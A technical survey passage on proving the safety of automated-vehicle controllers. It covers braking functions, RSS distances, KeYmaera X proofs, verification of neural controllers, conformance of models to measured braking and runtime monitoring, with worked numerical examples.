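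*Separate junctions.* Each car may have at most one merge, crossing or junction in view ahead, and the roads from which other vehicles approach it may not contain any others. In the yield example, the car has to check 78 m of the main road, so that stretch may not contain another side road. Otherwise a vehicle could turn onto the main road 20 m from the junction, although the controller's decision was based on a gap of 78 m. Many town streets have side roads and driveways less than 78 m apart.

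The proof assumes that the furthest visible point on the road ahead never moves back towards the car, and that the view into side roads never shrinks. Real traffic often breaks this assumption. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that other vehicles as well as buildings can block a car's sensors, and that hidden vehicles may then appear suddenly. On an open road, the proof tolerates some loss of view, because the car only needs to see as far as the distance it takes to stop from the speed limit. At 50 km/h, a reduction from 100 m to 40 m does no harm. If a van pulls across and leaves only 20 m visible, the car can no longer stop within the road it can see, and C is undefined.

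A planner can be less cautious about hidden traffic than one that always places an imaginary car at the edge of the view. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) use reachability analysis to track where hidden vehicles could be over time. Their planner also accounts for what the car may see later, including the possibility that it sees nothing. It guarantees collision avoidance while driving less cautiously, which they demonstrated in a simulated scenario with a blocked view.

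The clearance condition relies on speed limits not rising near junctions, because it uses the limit at the approaching vehicle's current position. Suppose that 60 m before the junction the limit rises from 50 to 80 km/h and the vehicle starts to accelerate at 2.5 m/s². When the merging car has cleared the critical distance, the vehicle is 22 m from the meeting point and needs 56 m to stop. A controller could avoid this problem by using the highest limit along the approach.

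The proof requires a control period Δt short enough that v · Δt ≤ B(v) for every speed v from the lowest speed limit upwards. A car's free space may be only B(V) long, so the car must not travel further than this in one period. At 5 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² stops in 0.28 m but covers 1.39 m in a second. Bozga and Sifakis therefore arrive at a maximum period of about 200 milliseconds in their example. If the lowest limit is 30 km/h, the same formula allows a period of 1.2 seconds.

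The theorem assumes correct perception, taking the map of surrounding vehicles and signals as given. According to Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, safety-critical systems need a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Perception relies heavily on such components, so the proof does not cover a large part of the risk.

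The proof assumes that traffic obeys the rules. Each car is responsible for its own free space and relies on others to respect it, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. However, the British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* show that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43 per cent of car drivers exceeded the speed limit on 30 mph roads and 44 per cent did so on motorways.

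In the yield example, if the vehicle 78.4 m away is speeding at 65 km/h instead of travelling at 50, it is 13.4 m from the meeting point after 3.6 seconds but needs 47.9 m to stop. It may still avoid the merging car, which is moving and accelerating, but the proof no longer guarantees this. Planning for 65 km/h would restore the guarantee but increase the required gap to 113 m.

Drivers also ignore red lights. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's web page *Red light running* cites a 2023 survey in which 27 per cent of drivers admitted that, in the past 30 days, they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. The clearance condition for lights checks whether other vehicles are in the junction, but not whether a vehicle approaching a red light is slowing down.

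The theorem assumes that every vehicle uses these policies, which is a stronger condition than lawful driving. A human driver who follows two seconds behind another car at 100 km/h has 56 m of free road, but the policy requires 113.5 m. The theorem therefore does not cover today's mixed traffic, even if the automated car follows the policy.

### What remains to be shown about each car

The proof contains no equations for tyres, brakes or engines. Each step considers one car, the obstacle it is following and the vehicles that might cross its path. A hundred more cars would add instances of the same argument but no new steps, whereas they would add 600 variables to a joint dynamic model with six state variables per car.

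The cars can also differ from one another, as long as the clearance conditions use the right braking function for each.

The proof replaces a model of the car's dynamics with the assumption that each car stops within B(v) and responds to commands as C predicts. Li and colleagues count this assumption among the "nominal conditions" for testing autopilots, under which the vehicle has no defects and carries out its controller's commands faithfully. The theorem requires the assumption to hold for every vehicle in the traffic, because a car that needs more than B(v) to stop can hit others that have followed all the rules. The proof cannot establish that a car meets the assumption, so the evidence has to come from the car itself.

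The requirements on the car and the control period also affect each other. For the earlier car with a half-second brake delay, a period of 0.2 s is too short for any braking function that depends on speed alone. With a period of one second, B(v) = 0.5v + v²/8 satisfies the one-step condition, but v · Δt ≤ B(v) holds only at 4 m/s or more, so every speed limit on the route must be at least 14.4 km/h. Using B(v) = v + v²/8 instead meets both requirements at every speed and permits a limit of 5 km/h. However, the controller then has to leave 142.5 m instead of 127.5 m for a stop from 30 m/s.

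## Proofs that keep a simple equation of motion

Between the two functions and a full dynamic model lies a description with two equations,

x′ = v,  v′ = a,

where x is the car's position, v its speed, and a an acceleration between fixed limits for braking and speeding up. The controller picks a new value of a from time to time, and the car follows the equations until the next choice. A system that mixes separate decisions with continuous motion in this way is called a hybrid system.

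The proofs don't have to assume the stopping distance, because v²/(2b) follows from the equations for a car that can brake at b. They still assume the value of b and that the car delivers the acceleration its controller commands. Adding tyre friction would make the proofs much harder because, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) points out, the solution to the equations would no longer be a simple formula.

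### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule built on these equations is the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a rear car at speed v₁ behind a front car at speed v₂, it is

d = v₁ρ + ½Aρ² + (v₁ + Aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if this is negative. The response time ρ is the longest time before the rear car starts to brake. In the worst case, the rear car spends all of it accelerating at its maximum rate A, which accounts for the first two terms. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop, braking at b₁, the least deceleration it is sure to achieve. The last term is the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as it possibly can, at b₂.

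Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, A = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 26 m while accelerating to 27 m/s and another 91.1 m while braking, for a total of 117.1 m. The front car stops in 39.1 m, so the safe distance is 78.1 m, or about three seconds of driving at 25 m/s.

The first three terms add up to a braking function B(v₁) that includes a reaction time, so the rule becomes B(v₁) ≤ gap + v₂²/(2b₂). The right-hand side is the free distance that Wang and colleagues used in their second series of simulations.

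Including the reaction time in B caused trouble for the car with slow brakes, because the formula counted the delay again after it was over. RSS avoids this by using the reaction time only to decide when the rear car must start braking. At a gap of d or more, the rear car may choose any acceleration within its limits. Below d, it must brake at b₁ or harder, and from then on it needs a gap of only v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂), which is 39.1 m in the example.

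### The dispute over the braking limits

To use the formula, a developer needs values for b₁ and b₂, and the safe distance depends heavily on them. If the rear car in the example might manage only 2 m/s², the distance rises from 78 to 169 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it rises to 86 m. The front car's limit is hard to determine because the rear car has no way to measure the condition of another car's tyres and brakes.

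This is Koopman, Osyk and Weast's main criticism, because limits that hold on every road can require gaps of hundreds of metres. They propose keeping the formula but using separate limits for each narrow set of conditions.

Another reply is that the proofs do not depend on particular numbers. Strauss and Mitsch leave all the limits as symbols, so one proof covers every choice, and they suggest using simulation to pick suitable values. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, also let the reaction time and braking force vary within their limits during the journey. Nobody therefore has to repeat the proof when the road gets wet. But the original objection remains, because someone still has to supply limits that hold for both cars.

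### A small braking model in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements about hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is a program for constructing and checking proofs in it. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a model small enough to prove by hand. A car must never be moving at or beyond a critical position c, such as a stop line. Slightly simplified, the theorem is

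c − x ≥ v²/(2b) → [(*propose*; *decide*; *move*)*] (x ≥ c → v = 0).

The left-hand side is the starting condition, that the car can still stop in time. The semicolons mean that the three steps follow one another, and the star after the round brackets means that they repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The steps are:

- *propose*: r := *; ?(−n ≤ r ≤ A). Some planner proposes an acceleration r. The star gives r an arbitrary value, and the question mark keeps only the runs in which the condition after it is true. The proof therefore covers every planner whose proposals stay between −n and A.
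- *decide*: if c − x ≥ D, then a := r, else a := −b. The controller accepts the proposal if enough road is left and otherwise brakes fully.
- *move*: t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T. The car follows the equations for at most T seconds and never rolls backwards.

The threshold D is vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b), which is the RSS distance for a stationary front car, with the control period T as the response time.

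The invariant is the starting condition itself. To see that every step preserves it, consider the point at which the car would stop under full braking, E = x + v²/(2b). Its rate of change is

E′ = v + va/b = v(1 + a/b).

Under full braking, a = −b and E stays where it is. With any other acceleration, E moves forward by (1 + a/b) times the distance travelled, which in one period is at most

(1 + A/b)(vT + ½AT²).

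Adding this to the stopping distance v²/(2b) gives D. So if the controller accepts a proposal only when c − x ≥ D, the stopping point is still no further than c at the end of the period. If the car is ever at or beyond c, the invariant implies v²/(2b) ≤ 0, so v = 0.

With b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. Its stopping point can move forward by at most 2.8 m in one period, so the controller accepts proposals as long as at least 42.8 m remain.

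The user supplies the invariant to KeYmaera X, and the tool splits the theorem into three claims: the invariant holds at the start, each round preserves it, and it implies the desired property. The tool then applies proof rules that remove the program steps and differential equations until only inequalities between real numbers are left. Algorithms can in principle decide any such statement, but the time they need grows so fast that people often have to break the statement into smaller ones first.

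### An error that only occurs between decisions

Selvaraj and colleagues verified five versions of this controller. The first, described above, assumes that the car might accelerate at A even when the planner has requested deceleration, so it intervenes earlier than necessary. Another version replaces A in D with the proposed acceleration r.

That change introduces an error. Suppose the car travels at 2 m/s with 0.3 m left before the line, the planner proposes braking at 4 m/s², full braking is 8 m/s² and the period is one second. The changed formula gives 2 − 2 + (2 − 4)²/16 = 0.25 m, so the controller accepts the proposal. But at 4 m/s² the car needs 0.5 m to stop and overshoots the line by 0.2 m. The formula applies the braking for the whole second, although the car stops after half a second. In the formula, the car then reverses and ends the period where it started. The corrected version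 uses v²/(2·4) whenever the car would stop within the period.

The proof attempt exposes this error because *move* may end at any moment up to T, so the guarantee must hold throughout the period. Selvaraj and colleagues show that adding one test, ?(t = T), makes the faulty controller provable. The test removes every run that ends early, including those where the car stops halfway through the period. A machine-checked proof can therefore be correct and still miss a collision if a condition in the model excludes the dangerous runs.

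They also used KeYmaera X to prove that, for any speed and any permitted values of the limits, the corrected version never intervenes earlier than either the first version or one that compares required decelerations. Simulation could have compared these designs only in selected cases.

In the published models, each assumption becomes a requirement on another part of the car. The planner must keep its proposals between −n and A, and the module that sets c must not choose a point closer than v²/(2b). The condition v ≥ 0 rules out steep, slippery roads on which the car might slide backwards. The part that carries out the commands must follow them exactly, which real cars do not do. Selvaraj and colleagues write that the logic can express delays and disturbances, but that the difficulty is then finding the invariants. They found all five of their invariants by hand.

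### Proving the RSS distance

Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS distance is safe for two cars in the same lane. Their invariant is that the rear car, braking at b₁, would stop no farther along the road than the front car, braking at b₂. In their model, the response time is the longest interval between two decisions, and a commanded acceleration takes effect at once, so the proof does not cover a brake that responds half a second after the command.

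They also proved that the distance d cannot be shorter, because if the cars start any closer together, there is a run in which they collide. Within this model, any excess distance therefore comes from cautious values for the limits, not from the formula.

A second pair of theorems covers cars driving towards each other in one lane. Both have to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each car travels during its response time. For two cars at 15 m/s with the limits from the earlier example, the safe distance is 104 m.

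KeYmaera X could not finish the arithmetic for the same-direction proof in reasonable time, so Strauss and Mitsch supplied intermediate inequalities that compare the formula with the solution of the equations of motion term by term. They do not report running times. The printed article contains errors, including a safe-distance formula that has ½A where it should have ½Aρ², which makes the distance too short for response times over one second.

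The verified rule allows a range of accelerations, but a real program has to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch use refinement, which means proving that everything the program can do is also possible under the rule, so the safety proof applies to the program too. They did this for a simple controller and proved that their translation of such controllers into Python preserves safety if the rounding of decimal numbers is ignored. Sideways motion remains unproved, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping.

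### A neural controller that passed its tests

Prebet and colleagues verified a similar rule for a motorway car and then checked neural networks against it. The task came from a case study set by the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. Their rule contains the same term, (1 + a/b) times the distance travelled, and the same separate case for a car that stops within the period.

The braking formulas also cover danger from behind, because a slower car that accelerates to the speed limit seems to brake to a stop when viewed by an observer moving at the limit. If the limit is 30 m/s and the car travels at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s², a follower driving at the limit gains 25 m on it before their speeds match. The car therefore needs a gap of more than 25 m plus a car length.

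The two safety theorems hold for journeys of any length. KeYmaera X checked each in about 15 seconds, and the longest proof in the project, which simplified the condition for the networks, took 105 seconds. These times don't include the human work of finding the proofs.

The networks chose whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A program called NCubeV searched for every situation in which the car could still avoid a crash but the network chose an action the rule forbids. Prebet and colleagues then tried to reproduce crashes from these situations in a simulator.

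| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with unsafe choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced with a front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network had hardly ever driven behind a hard-braking car in training. In 1,000 test runs behind one, it crashed 996 times, although every run began in a state from which the controlled car could stop. When a runtime check derived from the proof replaced its unsafe choices, the network had no crashes in the same test.

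Prebet and colleagues made sudden braking common in the second network's training. The network completed 1,000 runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the search still found thousands of unsafe regions that random testing had not reached.

In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of its crashes with a braking front car, the simulated car still hit the one ahead when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network, which the theorem rules out. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, the emergency stops succeeded, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained. The simulator also differed from its written specification. With its original settings, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s on that command.

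### One invariant for many cruise controls

In the McMaster University study *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, Vakili, Singh and colleagues first proved an invariant for any vehicle that follows the two equations of motion. They then designed a particular cruise control and showed that it refines the general model.

In the general model, the car and the one ahead can both brake at up to B. The invariant is

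v₁² − v₂² < 2B · gap,

so the car behind can always avoid a collision by braking fully. If the gap falls to (v₁² − v₂²)/(2B) plus a margin for the response time, the car has to brake at B. Otherwise it may do anything between full braking and full acceleration. The margin is once again (1 + A/B) times the distance travelled while accelerating. They proved this model with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

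The particular design has three modes, in which the car holds the driver's chosen speed, follows a slower car at a chosen time gap, or brakes fully in an emergency. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s behind another at 20 m/s, with B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s², a response time of 0.1 s and a chosen time gap of 1.5 s. If it slows at a comfortable 2.4 m/s², it enters the following mode at 140 m. The emergency mode begins at 35 m, so a normal approach never triggers it. Because the general model permits any acceleration outside the emergency zone, an engineer can retune the other two modes for comfort or fuel economy without proving again that the car avoids collisions.

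The second stage also corrected a mistaken assumption about the controller's behavior. The first specification required the car to slow down whenever the car ahead was slower. In simulation, however, an ordinary feedback controller kept accelerating briefly after the car ahead began to slow, because its command depends partly on accumulated past errors. Vakili and colleagues changed the formal model to allow this.

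Their extension to cars with different brakes contains an error. They replace the safe gap with v₁²/(2B) − v₂²/(2b), where b is the front car's braking limit, and do not restrict which car brakes harder. For the same speeds with B = 8 and b = 4 m/s², the formula gives 6.3 m, or 10.0 m with the margin. If both cars brake fully from 10.0 m apart, they collide after 1.4 seconds while still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. They would need a gap of 12.5 m to avoid colliding. The formula is reliable only if the rear car brakes no harder than the front car. Strauss and Mitsch assume this, as do Prebet and colleagues. The general proof is unaffected because it uses the same B for both cars.

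### Computing the controller instead of proving it

In all these studies people had to find the invariant. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, had a computer find it, together with the controller. They also kept air drag and rolling resistance in the equation:

m v′ = F − f₀ − f₁v − f₂v².

F is the combined force of the engine and brakes, limited to comfortable values, and the other terms are the resistance. For the 1,370 kg car, the resistance is about 480 N at 30 m/s, which adds 0.35 m/s² to a braking limit of 2.95 m/s². The car then stops in 143 m instead of 153 m. Leaving resistance out of a braking function is therefore safe, and in this case overestimates the stopping distance by only 10 m.

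The computation starts with the set of all states in which the time gap to the car ahead is at least one second. It keeps only the states from which some permitted force can hold the car in the set for another half-second, whatever the car ahead does. Removing states can leave others without such a force, so the computation repeats this step until the set stops changing. The car can stay in the final set forever, and the controller consists of the permitted forces at each state that keep it there.

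Nilsson and colleagues did this in two ways. The first replaced the drag curve with a straight line, reserved a little engine force to cover the difference, and described the sets by linear inequalities. This method took 1 minute and 50 seconds. The second divided speeds and gaps into a grid, as Kekatos did for the anti-lock brake. Building the grid model took 70 hours and finding the controller took another 18, but this method can handle nonlinear equations directly.

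They tested both controllers in CarSim, an industrial simulator whose car model has more than 30 state variables, and the controllers met every requirement in a scenario with a car cutting in. But the guarantee depends on the car ahead braking very gently, never harder than 0.97 m/s². With a limit of 3 m/s² and a higher top speed for that car, the safe set shrank considerably. Even 3 m/s² is less than half of what brake approval requires. The method also ignores sensor noise and delays, and allows small violations between samples.

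The grid is slow partly because the algorithm treats its points as unrelated. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many systems are monotone, meaning that larger states, inputs and disturbances always lead to larger next states. Car-following fits this definition if "larger" means a faster car, a shorter gap and a slower car ahead. If two cars receive the same command, the one that is now faster and closer to the car ahead will not be slower or further back a moment later.

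If a car can stay safe at a given speed and gap, a slower car with a longer gap can too. For each pair of speeds of the following car and the car ahead, there is therefore a shortest safe gap, and every longer gap is also safe. Only the hardest braking by the car ahead needs to be checked. The grid of Nilsson and colleagues has about 1.2 million points but only 2,911 pairs of speeds, and a search needs to find just one gap for each pair. These gaps define a function from the two speeds to a distance, which is a braking function when the car ahead is stationary.

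Another weakness of grid methods is that a failed search may only mean the grid was too coarse. Saoud and colleagues build two simplified models. A controller found for the first also works for the original system, and if none exists for the second, none exists for the original. A fine enough grid brings the two models as close together as the user wants. The method applies to requirements that remain true when the state gets smaller, such as keeping a safe gap. A minimum speed is not such a requirement, because slowing down can violate it.

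### How this compares with the two functions

The two approaches agree for a car that brakes at a constant rate b. The calculation that E′ = 0 under full braking derives the one-step condition for B(v) = v²/(2b) from the equation of motion. A proof in KeYmaera X could therefore establish the contract that Bozga and Sifakis assume for each car, and their traffic proof could build on it. Combining the proofs this way would be useful because the machine-checked proofs above cover two cars in a lane, while Bozga and Sifakis's proof covers junctions and any number of cars.

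The braking function can describe more kinds of car. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s² below 20 m/s but only at 5 m/s² above. A proof with one constant limit has to use 5 m/s² throughout, which gives a stopping distance of 90 m from 30 m/s. A braking function can use both rates and gives 83 m. In traffic, though, assumptions about the car ahead matter more. At 100 km/h, the 2024 controller of Bozga and Sifakis leaves a gap of 113.5 m because it treats the car ahead as a fixed obstacle. RSS requires 75 m with the same braking limit of 3.4 m/s², a response time of 0.2 s and a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Wang and colleagues achieved a similar reduction with a braking function, so the reduction does not depend on having the equation of motion.

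One advantage of the equation for checking is that it describes the car at every moment of the control period, which is how Selvaraj and colleagues caught the case where the car stops partway through. The conditions on the speed-control function C concern the end of the period, so the time in between has to be handled separately in the proof. KeYmaera X also checks every proof step, whereas Bozga and Sifakis wrote their proof by hand and left out lane changes.

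Neither approach in its basic form handles a brake that builds up force gradually. Modeling such a brake would make acceleration a third state variable in the equation of motion, and the invariant v²/(2b) ≤ c − x would no longer be enough. The stopping distance B(v, a) from *Vision Zero*, which takes the current deceleration into account, is a natural candidate for a stronger invariant.

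## Carrying a proof from the model to the real car

A proof about a model cannot establish that the model fits a real car. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a bouncing ball. KeYmaera X can prove that the ball in a simple model never rises above its starting height. The proof would still be valid if the file were renamed from "bouncing-ball" to "car", but the new name would not make any car safer. The model does not even fit a real ball, because it assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces.

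Engineers can compare the model with measurements before the car goes on the road. They can also build the comparison into the car, so that it runs during every journey.

### Reachset conformance

The comparison needs a precise standard. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, use a relation called reachset conformance. A test case m consists of a starting state and a sequence of commands. Because of disturbances, the same test case can lead to different outputs, such as positions and speeds. The model conforms to the car if

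outputs the car can produce ⊆ outputs the model can produce

at every time step and for every possible test case.

Safety properties transfer from the model to the car if the model's possible positions include all of the car's. Then if none of the model's positions touches an obstacle, none of the car's can. The condition is also necessary, because if the car could reach a position that the model cannot, the property of never reaching that position would hold for the model but not for the car.

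In the braking example from reachability analysis, the starting speed was 19.5 to 20.5 m/s and the deceleration was 6 to 8 m/s², so the model's position after one second is between 15.5 and 17.5 m. A real car that starts within this speed range and covers 17.8 m in that second does not conform to the model. If the car always covers between 16 and 17 m, it conforms, and the only drawback of the unused part of the position range is some lost performance.

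In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) compare reachset conformance, which treats each moment separately, with two stricter relations. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each complete sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance also requires it to reproduce the internal states, and their method tests this one step at a time from each measured state. This stepwise test suits the proofs based on B, which examine one control period at a time from whatever state the previous one ended in. Evidence for B should therefore include periods that begin mid-manoeuvre, when the brakes may be only partly applied.

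### Adding uncertainty until the model fits

Engineers can make a model conform to their measurements by adding uncertainty to it. Suppose the car in a model brakes at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s, so its predicted speed after one second is 13.0 m/s. In three real stops, the measured speeds at that point are 12.7, 13.1 and 13.4 m/s. If the modeled deceleration may differ from 7 m/s² by up to 0.4 m/s², the predicted range becomes 12.6 to 13.4 m/s, which covers all three measurements.

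The range of speeds the model predicts depends on where engineers add the uncertainty. Attributing the differences between the model and the measurements to an uncertain deceleration gives a range of 1.6 m/s after two seconds, because the error accumulates, while attributing them to the speed sensor keeps the range at 0.8 m/s. Lützow and Althoff let the user add uncertainty at several places in the model. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation, then finds the amounts of uncertainty that cover every measurement while keeping the reachable sets as small as possible.

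A fourth stop that ends at 13.6 m/s would refute the fitted model. But no number of stops within the range can prove conformance, because the definition covers every test case and disturbance, including ones nobody has measured.

Lützow and Althoff tried the method on EDGAR, an automated vehicle, using a kinematic model with five state variables. They fitted the uncertainty to 84 drives of 6 time steps each and checked it on 304 others of 10 steps each. With the vehicle's geometry known, 98.9 per cent of the new measurements lay within the model's sets. When the program also estimated the geometry from the data, 93.6 per cent did.

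| Enlargement of the fitted uncertainty | Measurements covered, geometry known | Measurements covered, geometry estimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| 1.2 times | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| 3 times | 100% | 100% |

Strictly speaking, the new measurements refuted both fitted models. Lützow and Althoff conclude from the large factor that the data contain outliers, and suggest removing them. Removing them is reasonable if a sensor glitched, but it would be risky for a braking function, because an unusually long stop may be exactly the case the bound has to cover.

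The fitted model also includes measurement errors of up to 2.8 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. If a verifier treats the position error as uncertainty about where the car is, every obstacle needs up to 2.8 m of extra clearance.

### How much a finite number of tests can guarantee

The 2024 method gave no guarantee for new data. The 2026 paper by Lützow and colleagues adds one that is statistical. Suppose the n test cases and the next one are independent samples from the same distribution, and the fit adjusts d amounts of uncertainty. Then the probability that the model covers the next case is, on average over possible data sets, at least

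1 − d/(n + 1).

A second formula gives the confidence that a data set has produced a model with at least the desired coverage. For a simulated pendulum with d = 5, a data set of 500 runs is enough to guarantee 95 per cent coverage with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

### A brake on a test bench

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a car brake. Its main theorem allows engineers to test components separately. If the model of the hydraulic unit covers every pressure that the real unit can produce, and the model of the brake disc covers every torque that can result from each pressure, the combined model covers every torque that the complete brake can produce. The same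 holds for components working in parallel and for feedback loops in which each input depends only on earlier outputs.

On the test bench, a front brake disc turned with the inertia of an electric car. Eight tests each provided 1.5 seconds of measurements from braking at 100 km/h, at a constant commanded pressure of 54 bar. The tests differed in the temperature and surface of the disc. In one, the testers sprayed water on the disc during braking, and in another they had let it corrode for several days. The hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 3.9 m.

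No single model without uncertainty matched all the conditions. A model fitted jointly to six tests had a mean squared pressure error roughly 8 to 17 times as large as those of models fitted to individual tests. Fitting a separate model for each combination of the listed temperatures and surfaces would take 96 models. One model with uncertainty, fitted to the same six tests, covered those six and the two the researchers had held back.

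Those two successes are weak evidence. The model has six adjustable amounts of uncertainty and the fit used six tests, so the formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, about 14 per cent. A second model, assembled from separately fitted hydraulic and friction models, had 21 such amounts and eight tests, so the formula gives no guarantee. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, with varying pressure commands as well as conditions.

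In a ninth test, the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller's software. The pressure rose faster, and the old model no longer covered it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, so they had to enlarge the uncertainty to include the new test. A braking function likewise needs new evidence after a change to the brake software, even if the hardware is the same.

The bench measured pressure and torque, not stopping distance. To derive B(v) from these measurements, engineers would have to add models of the tyre, the road and the car's motion, each with its own evidence. The theorem would then cover all the models together, but each added model increases the uncertainty. The brake model assembled from parts already had wider torque ranges than the one fitted as a whole.

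### Checking the model while driving

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, checks whether the car conforms to the model on the current journey instead of trying to prove that it conforms on every journey. A safety theorem in differential dynamic logic covers every possible run of the model, so it applies to the car's observed behaviour if that behaviour matches one of those runs.

The monitor therefore has to determine whether the model has a run that leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. In the logic this is

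⟨*model*⟩ (x = x⁺ and v = v⁺),

where x and v are the position and speed, x⁺ and v⁺ are their new values, and the angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run". A car cannot evaluate this directly, so KeYmaera X reduces it to arithmetic in advance, as it does in a safety proof. For the small braking model of Selvaraj and colleagues, with a critical position c, the result amounts to these conditions:

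- The commanded acceleration a is between −n and A if c − x ≥ D, and is −b otherwise.
- The time t since the last decision is at most T.
- The motion matches the command, so v⁺ = v + at and x⁺ = x + vt + ½at², and neither speed is negative.

The car only has to insert its measurements. Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so a practical monitor needs a tolerance.

Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before the car carries it out, a model monitor checks the motion that followed, and a prediction monitor checks whether a limited deviation from the model could make the next state unsafe. They explain that monitoring the invariant, B(v) ≤ F, would detect problems too late, because the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback works once the invariant fails.

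The earlier car, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, is travelling at 20 m/s with 42 m left, which is less than the threshold D of 42.8 m. If the planner issues a command to hold speed, the controller monitor rejects it and the car brakes fully. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because the rejected command never reached the wheels.

After 0.1 s of full braking, the speed should be 19.5 m/s. If it is 19.7 m/s instead, the car is braking at only 3 m/s², and the model monitor detects the difference. But the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing. At 3 m/s² it needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it will pass the critical position. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the monitors to uncertain measurements, also distinguishes violations that a fallback can undo from those it cannot. A fallback can undo a violation if the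 action that caused it has had no permanent physical effect, as when a wrong command has not reached the brakes.

The prediction monitor warns earlier if the deviation has a known limit. If the car's acceleration may differ from the command by 1 m/s², a command to hold 20 m/s for one period could leave the car at 20.1 m/s, so the monitor requires 42.4 m instead of 42.0 m. If the brakes may also fall short by 1 m/s², the invariant must use a braking rate of 4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance from 40 to 50 m. The proof now assumes that the model's error stays below a limit rather than that the model is exact, and that limit still needs evidence.

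The monitors must also run correctly on a real computer, which cannot calculate with exact real numbers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) developed *VeriPhy*, which generates the executable program from the verified model through a chain of proofs, and tried it on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during operation.

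### Monitoring Autoware

Ishii applied this combination of proof and monitoring to Autoware's trajectory-following controller, writing the monitor by hand. The simplified model, adapted from a ground-robot model by Bohrer and colleagues, avoids sines and cosines by placing the car at the origin and letting the next waypoint move towards it:

x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a.

Here x is the distance to the waypoint straight ahead, y its distance to the left, and k the curvature of the car's path. The controller may choose any k and a that meet certain conditions. One condition keeps the waypoint within a distance ε of the arc the car is following. Another ensures that the car can slow down in time. If the car is above the highest permitted speed at the waypoint, vh, it must satisfy

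(1 + |k|ε)² · [vT + ½aT² + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2b)] + ε ≤ x.

The square brackets contain the distance travelled in one period plus the braking distance from the new speed to vh. Apart from the allowance for the curved path and the tolerance ε, this is the condition on C for a single speed limit.

Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that the car stays within the band around the arc, and that its speed is in the permitted range whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint. A second theorem states that while the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of commands will take the car to the waypoint.

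Ishii then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, once with a simple simulator and once with AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. A script divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each leading to one waypoint, and checked the conditions at every step. There were up to 2,817 stretches from the simple simulator and up to 2,054 from AWSIM. The next table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

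| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row is the most important, because a car that met every condition and still missed its waypoint would have shown that the monitor was unreliable. This never happened with any tolerance Ishii tried. However, the theorems do not apply to the stretches that violated a condition. Some of these violations came from acceleration commands of up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, although the controller was supposed to limit them to 1 m/s² and the proof allowed only 1.5 m/s².

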